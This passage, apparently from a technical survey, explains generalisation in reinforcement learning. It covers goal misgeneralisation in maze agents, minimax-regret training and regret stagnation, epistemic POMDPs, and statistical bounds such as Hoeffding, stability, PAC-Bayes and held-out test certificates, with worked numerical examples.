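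Their model explains this by giving every feature a value and adding up the values of an object's features. Training on an object raises its total to a fixed target, then stops. In a simplified version, all values start at 0, all features change equally fast, and the target is 4:

| Training so far | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

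Before the second stage, the black cross already has a value of 2 from its shape, so training adds only 2 more, split between black and cross, whereas training on the black cross alone would have given black a value of 2. The agent therefore prefers a red ring to a black ring, although its most recent training rewarded a black object. In the model, the odds of choosing one object over another depend on the difference in their values. With a difference of 1, the agent picks the red ring in 73% of the cases where it reaches either ring.

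The full model lets features differ in how fast they change and affect one another. Its 57 fitted parameters are shared by 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two. The evidence that the order of the stages matters is weaker. Swapping them significantly changed some agents' choices, but a model that ignored the order fitted nearly as well overall.

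Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one algorithm, which could be a serious limitation. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* describes more than 1,000 agents trained on an ambiguous goal in a simplified version of Procgen's Maze. The agents seemed to prefer colour to shape, the opposite of Brown and Young's result, because they detected the goal through one colour channel. The choice of channel was arbitrary and could change if training was repeated with a different random seed. A model of training history may therefore predict agents' average behaviour better than it predicts the behaviour of any single agent.

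### Regret that no policy can remove

The second theorem assumes that the policy can observe which task it is in. If it cannot, the smallest possible worst-case regret may be well above 0, and minimax regret training can stop improving the policy too early. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this regret stagnation.

In the main example, the adversary can choose T-mazes or ordinary mazes. A T-maze has a goal at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the agent can't see which. It gets 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. The best it can do against an adversary is to guess at random, which averages 0. Always choosing correctly would score 1, so the agent has a regret of 1 that no training can remove. In ordinary mazes the goal is visible and worth 0.9, so regret is never more than 0.9.

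Once the agent has learned to guess evenly, an adversary that maximises regret will therefore choose only T-mazes, so the agent gets no practice in ordinary mazes. It may score 0 in all of them and still satisfy the minimax regret objective, because its worst-case regret is 1, the lowest possible.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this situation. It adds to ε the difference between the smallest possible worst-case regret and the smallest average regret a policy could have in deployment. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve, this difference is 1 − 0 = 1. The most a policy can earn there is 0.9, so the guarantee is vacuous.

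The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, works in rounds:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and the levels that the adversary chooses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that could occur on those levels.
3. Minimise the worst-case regret on the remaining levels, changing the policy only in other situations.
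4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

In the example, the first round fixes the policy's behaviour in T-mazes, and the second moves on to ordinary mazes, which look different. The researchers prove that a new round never increases the worst-case regret on the remaining levels and leaves regret on the earlier ones unchanged. The new round may not reach the lowest possible regret on the remaining levels, because some of them may look like earlier levels at first, and the policy's behaviour in those situations is already fixed.

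ReMiDi, an algorithm based on this idea, was tested in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1, but both rewards are multiplied by ten when the answer is hidden. Guessing then has a regret of about 19.7, compared with at most 2 when the answer is visible. PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers and failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi did as well as PLR when the answer was hidden and was always right when it was visible.

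A second test used simulated robots. On some levels the robots had to walk, and on others they had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. The table shows the average walking scores.

| Robot | PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to contain much unavoidable regret, and they say that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that inaccurate regret estimates partly hide it. Stagnation could become more common as the estimates improve, even though Keys and Chests required better estimates. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observations could have come from earlier levels, which is easy in these games but may be impractical elsewhere.

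### A family of evaluation distributions

Even if we can't generate new tasks, we can prepare for different mixes of the training tasks. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove a guarantee that holds for every evaluation distribution in a family. They study supervised learning, where a model learns from examples, but a task can serve as an example if we can score every candidate policy on it.

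Their density-ratio condition is that no example is more than B times as likely under any distribution in the family as in training. They also assume that the family is finite and that losses lie between 0 and 1 and change gradually with the model's predictions. Their method weights the n training examples to imitate each distribution in turn, estimates every model's regret under it, and picks the model whose largest regret is smallest. With high probability, this model's regret under every distribution in the family is at most

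(the smallest worst-case regret of any available model) + a constant · [√(σ² · d/n) + B · d/n].

Here σ² is an upper bound on the average squared density ratio in training, and d grows with the variety of available models, the logarithm of the number of distributions, and the confidence required.

For the cheese mazes, B is 90 and σ² is 0.01 × 90² + 0.99 × 0.101² ≈ 81. Keeping the square-root term as small as it would be without a shift therefore takes about 81 times as many training mazes, because only one maze in a hundred has the cheese elsewhere. Like the earlier density-ratio conditions, this one fails if the family includes an uncovered task, because reweighting can only amplify tasks that appear in training.

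Agarwal and Zhang also explain why they minimise the largest regret rather than the largest loss. In their example, a model must predict a number, and its loss is the squared error. Under one distribution the number is always 0.1. Under the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model can predict only 0.3 or 0.6.

| Prediction | Loss when the number is 0.1 | Loss when it is 0 or 1 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
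|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest loss selects 0.6, which does slightly better on the random number and much worse on the fixed one. Any model has a loss of at least 0.25 on the random number, and regret removes this unavoidable loss from the comparison.

The cheese mazes show the same effect. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the adversary to look for low returns instead of high regret, usually about 80% of the mazes in its collection had no path to the cheese, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. Agents learned little from the unsolvable mazes and did badly even on ordinary ones.

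Minimising the largest regret can also lead to a poor choice. Suppose model A has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 under two distributions, model B has 0.51 and 0.4, and model C has 0 and 1. The largest regrets are 0.5 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.6 for C, so the rule selects A. Most people would prefer B, which is almost as good as A under the first distribution and far better under the second.

### Acting under uncertainty about a new task

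Even when new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, the best policy for the training tasks can be a poor choice for the new ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. With enough practice, it can read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in training.

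Suppose the robot reads only 80% of new maps correctly. Following the map then has an average return of M + 0.8 · (1 − M), where M is the covered mass, while looking through the windows averages 0.95 whatever M is. Following the map is better only if M is above 0.75. If the training zoos make up 10% of the prior, following the map averages 0.82. A robot that followed the map in familiar zoos and looked through the windows elsewhere would average 0.955, but the training return doesn't depend on what the robot does in unfamiliar zoos, so maximising it need not produce this policy.

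The map always shows where the otters are, but the robot doesn't know how to read a new map. Ghosh and colleagues treat this missing knowledge as hidden information. They start from a prior over possible worlds, where a world specifies how every task behaves, and use the training data to update it. Each episode takes place in a world drawn at random from those still consistent with the data, and the policy has to act without knowing which. This is the epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to lack of knowledge and a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in the epistemic POMDP.

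The best policy in this problem may be suboptimal in every world. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds and three actions. Action 1 earns 1 per step in the first world and −2 in the second, action 2 does the reverse, and waiting earns 0 in both. Waiting is never optimal if we know the world. Without that knowledge, actions 1 and 2 each earn −0.5 per step on average, so a policy that can't learn during the episode should wait. A policy that can use past rewards can do better by trying action 1 once. That first step earns −0.5 on average, but its reward reveals which action earns 1, and the policy can take that action at every later step.

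A policy that is very probably optimal can also do badly on average. Suppose one action earns 1 in 99% of possible worlds and −199 in the rest, while another always earns 0. The first is optimal with probability 0.99 but averages −1. Choosing between the two with equal probability averages −0.5.

To show that this matters in practice, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label until it is right or has made 20 guesses, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. They trained DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, on 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, the trained policy either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. A policy that worked through the labels in order of probability performed equally well in training but did much better on new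 pictures.

To see how large the difference can be, suppose the agent's training supports three labels for a new picture, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Strategy | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Guess at random each time, with equal probabilities | 2.0 |
| Guess at random each time, with the best fixed probabilities | 1.7 |
| Try the labels in order of probability | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 |

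The best fixed probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or about 47%, 33% and 19%. Guessing this way hedges against being wrong and needs no memory. Working through the labels also uses the information from each wrong guess. If the agent knows the labels of all its training pictures, all four strategies can have a perfect J_train. M and J_train are then the same in every row, but J_new ranges from −8 to −0.5.

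In the maze experiments, blindfolded demonstrators produced policies that search instead of relying on a memorised route. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, instead trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales these values to sum to one. Where the four disagree, it spreads its probability over several actions.

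With 200 training levels, LEEP had higher test returns than PPO in Procgen's Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With 50 levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided this decline. Training four policies without LEEP's penalty helped less, so the gain doesn't come only from having several policies.

LEEP is a crude approximation, since four selections of levels can represent only a little of an agent's uncertainty. Its supporting theory also covers only policies without memory, which can hedge by acting randomly but can't try the options one by one.

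## Guarantees from the number of tasks sampled

A policy that trains on 500 random Procgen levels covers about 0.00001% of the prior, so the coverage bound on J_all is vacuous. But if we freeze the policy and run it on another 500 random levels, its average score on them will very probably be close to its average over all 4.3 billion levels. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how many levels we draw rather than on their share of the prior, just as a poll of 1,000 random people gives a good estimate for a whole country.

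By Hoeffding's inequality, if n tasks are drawn independently from p and returns have a range of G, the policy's average return on the sample exceeds J_all by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²/G²). The bound doesn't depend on M or the number of possible tasks, so it holds even for a continuous prior, where M is 0.

The inequality requires the tasks to be random draws from p. Xie and colleagues use the first 500 seeds, which cover as much of the prior as 500 random seeds, but strictly speaking the inequality doesn't apply to them. The sample average also differs slightly from J_train, because a task drawn twice counts twice, whatever its probability under p.

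### The cost of choosing a policy on its training tasks

Hoeffding's inequality assumes we fix the policy before drawing the tasks, but training uses the tasks to choose the policy. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate policies, and each has an independent 50% chance of success on every task. If we draw 500 tasks, the luckiest candidate typically succeeds on about 59% of them, although its J_all is 0.5.

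The finite-class bound allows for this kind of luck. Suppose we list K candidate policies before drawing the tasks.

1. For any one candidate, the sample average exceeds J_all by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²/G²).
2. The probability that this happens for at least one of the K candidates is at most K times as large.
3. Setting K · e^(−2nt²/G²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives t = G · √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)).

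So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

J_all ≥ (sample average) − G · √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)).

This guarantee holds for whichever candidate training selects. With 500 tasks, 10,000 candidates, G = 1 and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln(200,000)/1,000) = 0.11, compared with 0.055 for a single policy. Choosing among 10,000 candidates therefore widens the margin about as much as discarding three quarters of the tasks would.

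Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, it can stay useful for a long list of them, but a neural network represents too many. Even 45 parameters of 32 bits each have 2^1,440 possible settings, enough to make the bound vacuous at 500 tasks.

### Stability instead of counting

Counting is even less practical if the policy has a memory. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) studies policies that base each action on everything they have observed so far. A policy trains on n tasks drawn from p and then acts for T steps on a new one. Its regret is measured against the policy with the lowest average cost under p. With two states, two actions, two possible costs and T = 10, there are about a billion possible histories, so the number of deterministic policies is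 2 to the power of about a billion. The finite-class bound on regret is vacuous until n reaches about 1.5 billion.

Some of this is unavoidable for a method that picks the policy with the lowest average cost in training. In one of their examples, each task has its own binary number with T digits. The agent sees the digits one at a time, with occasional errors, and its last action determines its cost. If the 2^T tasks are equally likely, 2^T draws miss about 37% of them, and nothing in the training data favors the right action for the missed tasks' numbers.

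Tamar and colleagues' remedy is to regularise training by adding to the objective a penalty that is smallest when the policy gives all actions equal probability. The penalty makes training stable, meaning that leaving out one training task barely changes the resulting policy. Stability helps for the same reason that the Good–Turing estimate works. Task j is a fair test of a policy trained without it. If training with task j produces nearly the same policy, then j is nearly a fair test of that policy too.

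A simplified version of the proof needs two facts about how far the policy moves, d, when we leave out one task:

- With a penalty of strength λ, the training loss rises by at least λd² when the policy moves a distance d from its optimum.
- A single task has a weight of only 1/n in the average, so leaving it out can account for a rise of at most b · d/n, where b limits how fast the loss on a task changes with the policy.

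Together, these facts give d ≤ b/(λn), so the loss on any task changes by at most b²/(λn). The first fact is standard for losses with a simple bowl shape. Losses in reinforcement learning lack this shape, so the researchers derive a version of it from results about how fast a particular training algorithm converges.

Their bound depends on D, the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same history in two different tasks, but not on the number of policies. D can grow exponentially with T, and it is infinite if some history is possible in one task and impossible in another. Even in the best case, D = 1, the bound is vacuous with fewer than about 2.5 million training tasks when T = 10, there are two actions, and costs are at most 1 per step.

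A second version does not depend on D when the number of possible tasks is finite, but it does depend on the probability of the rarest task. For 1,000 equally likely tasks and the same T, actions and costs, it needs about 130 million draws, although 3,000 draws already cover 95% of the prior. The theorems establish that regularisation can replace counting policies, but their numerical bounds are too weak to certify a policy's performance.

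*Multitask LQG Control* (2026) gives a bound for controllers of linear systems with random noise that depends on the number of training systems and how much the systems differ. The bound also assumes that the controller keeps unseen systems stable, because an unstable system's control cost can grow without limit, which would make G infinite. According to the paper, this assumption is reasonable if the training systems cover the distribution well enough, so the bound still requires a form of coverage.

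### Practising on the new task

There are infinitely many policies with adjustable action probabilities, so K is infinite. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, group policies whose action probabilities are almost the same in every state, and count the groups. For S states, A actions and H steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, training on about HSA/ε² tasks is enough to get an average return within ε of the best policy's. With 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 800,000 tasks.

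Matching the best single policy may still not be worth much if the policy can't tell which task it is in. In the T-mazes described earlier, for example, it can only guess, however many tasks it trains on. Ye and colleagues therefore also study agents that can practise on the new task. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. In training, it draws a sample of tasks, learns a good policy for each one and tests every policy on every task.
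2. It keeps a small set of policies that between them do well on nearly all the sampled tasks, and records the return it expects from each.
3. On the new task, it plays the policy with the highest expected return.
4. If the actual average differs from the expected return by more than chance would explain, it discards that policy and tries the next.

Over E episodes on the new task, the total regret is at most about √(C · E), where C is the size of the smallest training set whose covered mass (the total probability of its tasks) exceeds 1 − 1/√E. Coverage here determines how many policies the agent may have to try, not how often it fails.

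For 10,000 episodes, the threshold is 0.99. Reaching it takes about 990 of the 1,000 equally likely tasks from the earlier example, but only 100 tasks under the long-tailed prior. The average regret per episode, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.31 for the equally likely tasks and 0.10 for the long-tailed prior. The formula for learning from scratch, √(SAHE), gives 0.89 per episode with the state and action counts above. These figures show only how regret scales, since the full bound has an unknown constant and a logarithmic factor of about 9. Ye and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on √(C · E) in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

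The benefit of training can fade if the agent practises on the new task for long enough. Ye and colleagues construct a family of tasks on which even perfect knowledge of p eventually reduces total regret by at most a factor of 16, compared with an algorithm without it. Knowing p provides a fixed amount of information about the new task, while every episode of practice adds more. Training on many tasks therefore helps most when practice on the new one is short or expensive.

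### Compressing a language model

Zhu and colleagues' bound for language models refines the finite-class bound by giving models with shorter descriptions a larger share of the error probability. There are 2^L possible descriptions of L bits, so L · ln 2 replaces ln K for a model that needs L bits. With 456,285 mathematics questions, the bound is vacuous for any description longer than about 165 kilobytes. The description only has to specify how the trained model differs from the original one, but the usual fine-tuning methods change far too much for it to fit within that limit.

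Zhu and colleagues get around this in three steps, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters:

1. They train a teacher by reinforcement learning, with a large adapter (a set of extra weights added to the frozen model).
2. They train a student to match the teacher's probabilities for each word, while adjusting only 3,984 numbers.
3. They round each of these numbers to one of five values.

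The bound depends only on the final description, so the teacher can be any size. The table shows the description lengths and the resulting margins, calculated from the published formula at 95% confidence.

| Domain | Training prompts | Description of the student, bits | Margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
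| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

About 2.2 points of the margins come from measuring accuracy on a random 4,096 of the training prompts instead of all of them. The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the original model's, so the bounds prove that some of what the students learned carries over to new prompts. Part of what they learned may be the answer format, though, since the original model scored only about 4% on database queries, where answers had to be inside special tags.

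The compressed students also lost some accuracy, keeping between 84% and 97% of their teachers'. Training the small set of numbers directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guarantee by another 15 points on average.

Bounds of this type belong to the PAC-Bayes family, in which a prior over policies replaces the count K. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) extend this family to data in which successive steps depend on each other in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*. Their bound includes the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the process to stop depending on where it started. They report non-vacuous guarantees for Soft Actor-Critic, a common algorithm for continuous control.

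### Fresh held-out tasks

None of these costs arises if we freeze the policy and then draw new tasks to test it on. There is only one candidate, so K = 1 and

J_all ≥ (test average) − G · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 500 fresh tasks, G = 1 and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20/1,000) ≈ 0.055, regardless of the policy's form or number of parameters.

If each test is a simple pass or fail, exact binomial calculations give tighter bounds. Suppose the policy passes 490 of the 500 tests. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a pass rate of at least 92.5%, and the exact calculation guarantees at least 96.6%. If the policy passes all of 300 tests, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a policy that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

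These have to be 300 separate draws from p. Running the policy 100 times on each of three tasks also gives 300 results, but they are evidence about only three tasks. If the policy passes every time, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it has some chance of passing on at least 37% of tasks.

A held-out test can also bound J_new, which the coverage bound can't do. We discard any test task already in S, and the rest are independent draws from the uncovered part of p. With M = 0.8, about 100 of 500 draws will be new, which gives a margin of about 0.12 for J_new.

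Zhu and colleagues could have obtained a tighter guarantee from held-out questions than from training questions. Each of their training runs had 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it used at most 12,800 mathematics questions, less than 3% of the set. Most of the others could have served as a held-out test. Their own theorem for independent test data gives a margin of 2.4 points for 4,096 questions with 64 answers each, instead of 10.9, and it would apply to the more accurate teacher without compression. The compression bound is more useful when every available question has to go into training.

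### Many tasks, few runs on each

An average can hide complete failure on a minority of tasks. A policy that scores 0.9 on every task has the same J_all as one that scores 1 on 90% of tasks and 0 on the rest. For safety, we may prefer to know the share of tasks on which the policy's expected return reaches a threshold B.

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) introduced early algorithms with guarantees for unseen tasks. The user chooses a definition of safety, and the algorithm returns a policy that, with high probability, meets it on new tasks from the same distribution. But according to *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026), the analysis assumes that we know the policy's exact expected return on each sampled task. In practice, we have to estimate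 it from a limited number of runs.

Schnitzer and colleagues allow for both kinds of uncertainty:

1. Draw n fresh tasks and run the frozen policy m times on each.
2. For each task, calculate a lower limit on the policy's expected return, with 99.99% confidence.
3. Count the tasks whose lower limit is at least B.
4. Convert this count into a lower limit on the share of all tasks where the policy's expected return is at least B, allowing for unlucky draws of tasks and for a few wrong limits in step 2.

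The number of runs determines how high B can be. If the policy succeeds in all 100 runs on a task, the lower limit on its success rate there is 91.2%, so no task can count towards a threshold of 95%. With 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs, the lower limit is 99.1%.

The number of tasks determines how large a share we can certify. Schnitzer and colleagues' theorem is valid, but its bound is much looser than necessary here because it divides the allowed error probability among n + 1 versions of the bound. A shorter argument gives a tighter bound if every task gets the same number of runs. We count a task as passing if its lower limit is at least B. The n results are then independent, and the exact binomial calculation gives a lower bound on the share of all tasks that would pass. A task where the policy's expected return is below B can pass only if its lower limit is wrong, which has a probability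 of at most 0.0001. Subtracting 0.0001 from the lower bound therefore gives a valid lower bound on the share of tasks where the policy's expected return is at least B.

| Fresh tasks, all passing | Share certified by the published theorem | Share certified by the shorter argument |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 91% |
| 100 | 88% | 95% |
| 200 | 93% | 98% |

Both columns use the paper's overall confidence level of 99%.

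The researchers tested their certificates in four environments. In a grid world, an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges, and the chance of slipping varies between tasks. In Cheetah and Walker, simulated bodies of varying mass and size learn to move. In Zones, a robot must visit some coloured areas and avoid others, following instructions written as logical formulas. The researchers used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each in the grid world. In the other environments, they used between 50 tasks with 100 runs each and 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each.

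The certificates were checked against estimates of the true shares from 10 million runs per environment. Averaged over ten repetitions, the certificates were below but close to these estimates in every environment. In the grid world, they correctly ranked the policy that takes the longer but less slippery route above the other one. Calculating a certificate took less than 0.02 seconds on average for each threshold.

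An earlier method by some of the same researchers estimates the environment's transition probabilities and derives guarantees from them. With the same data, the new method's guarantees were consistently tighter. On a larger grid, the earlier method's guarantees became much weaker because it had more transitions to estimate. The new method's guarantees stayed about as close to the truth as before, because it doesn't estimate transitions and so isn't affected by the size of the environment.

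The choice of lower limit in step 2 also matters. For the returns in Cheetah and Walker, Hoeffding's inequality always gave a worse limit than a method that uses the whole distribution of observed returns. With many runs, a limit based on the variance of the returns was usually the tightest.

### Which guarantee to use

The three approaches need different information.

| Guarantee | What we need | Allowance for loss |
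|---|---|---|
| Coverage | M, and the policy's average return on S, weighted by p | (1 − M) · G |
| Training tasks | independent draws from p, and a list of candidates or a way of describing them, fixed in advance | G · √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)) |
| Held-out tasks | independent draws from p that played no part in choosing the policy | G · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) |

If we can draw and score new tasks, a held-out test is usually the best choice, because it doesn't require M or any knowledge of how training worked. This is the case in Procgen, where generating new levels is very easy.

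Coverage is better when a modest number of tasks keep recurring. With 1,000 equally likely tasks, 3,000 training draws leave about 5% uncovered, which is about as good as a held-out test on 500 tasks. After 10,000 draws, only 0.005% is uncovered, and a test based on Hoeffding's inequality would need about 700 million tasks to match that. If we know p exactly, the value of M is also certain, whereas the other two guarantees always have some chance of being wrong.

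A guarantee from the training tasks makes sense when M is small and there are too few tasks to set any aside. It is the hardest of the three to make useful, as the compression experiments show.

### How sampling guarantees fail

The most common mistake is probably reusing the test tasks. If a team tests 20 versions of a policy on the same 500 tasks and keeps the best, there are 20 candidates again, and the margin rises from 0.055 to 0.077. The margin can grow much more if the team uses each score to decide what to try next, because the list of candidates is no longer fixed in advance. A pass rate on 500 tasks can take 501 values, and each could lead to a different second version, whose score could in turn lead to a different third. A margin that allows for every possible path is 0.24 after ten versions. Reporting scores only to the nearest 10 percentage points would reduce it to 0.16, since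 the team would learn less from each test. Any further training after the last test produces a new policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Leakage, where the training data includes test tasks, has a similar effect. Suppose a policy succeeds on 60% of fresh tasks, but 100 of the 500 test tasks were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It will score about 68%, and subtracting the margin gives a false guarantee of 62.5%, above the true 60%. A fresh draw that happens to repeat a training task is not leakage, because J_all also includes such repeats.

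Leakage can happen before fine-tuning starts. Zhu and colleagues' bound requires the original model to be independent of the training prompts, because the bound measures each description relative to that model. Their mathematics questions come from a public dataset, so the original model may already have been trained on some of them, in which case the theorem doesn't strictly apply. A held-out test on the same questions would have this problem too.

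Tasks can also be less independent than they look. If someone makes 500 test prompts by rewording 50 questions ten times each, and the policy scores the same on every version of a question, the effective sample size is 50 and the margin is 0.17.

Finally, the guarantee applies only to the distribution p that supplied the tasks. Suppose a policy solves every maze except those of one kind, which make up 0.5% of p. It has a 22% chance of solving 300 random mazes in a row, and if it does, the conclusion that it fails less than 1% of the time is correct under p. But if that kind makes up 90% of the mazes in deployment, the policy will fail 90% of the time. If the total variation distance between p and the deployment distribution q is known, one can subtract G times that distance from the guarantee. Schnitzer and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

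A fresh sample from q avoids the problem. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four students on questions from the other three domains, which gave twelve guarantees for unfamiliar distributions. Nine were higher than the original model's accuracy. The guarantee on general knowledge for the student trained on mathematics was 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy, while the guarantee on mathematics for the student trained on database queries was 4.0 points below it.
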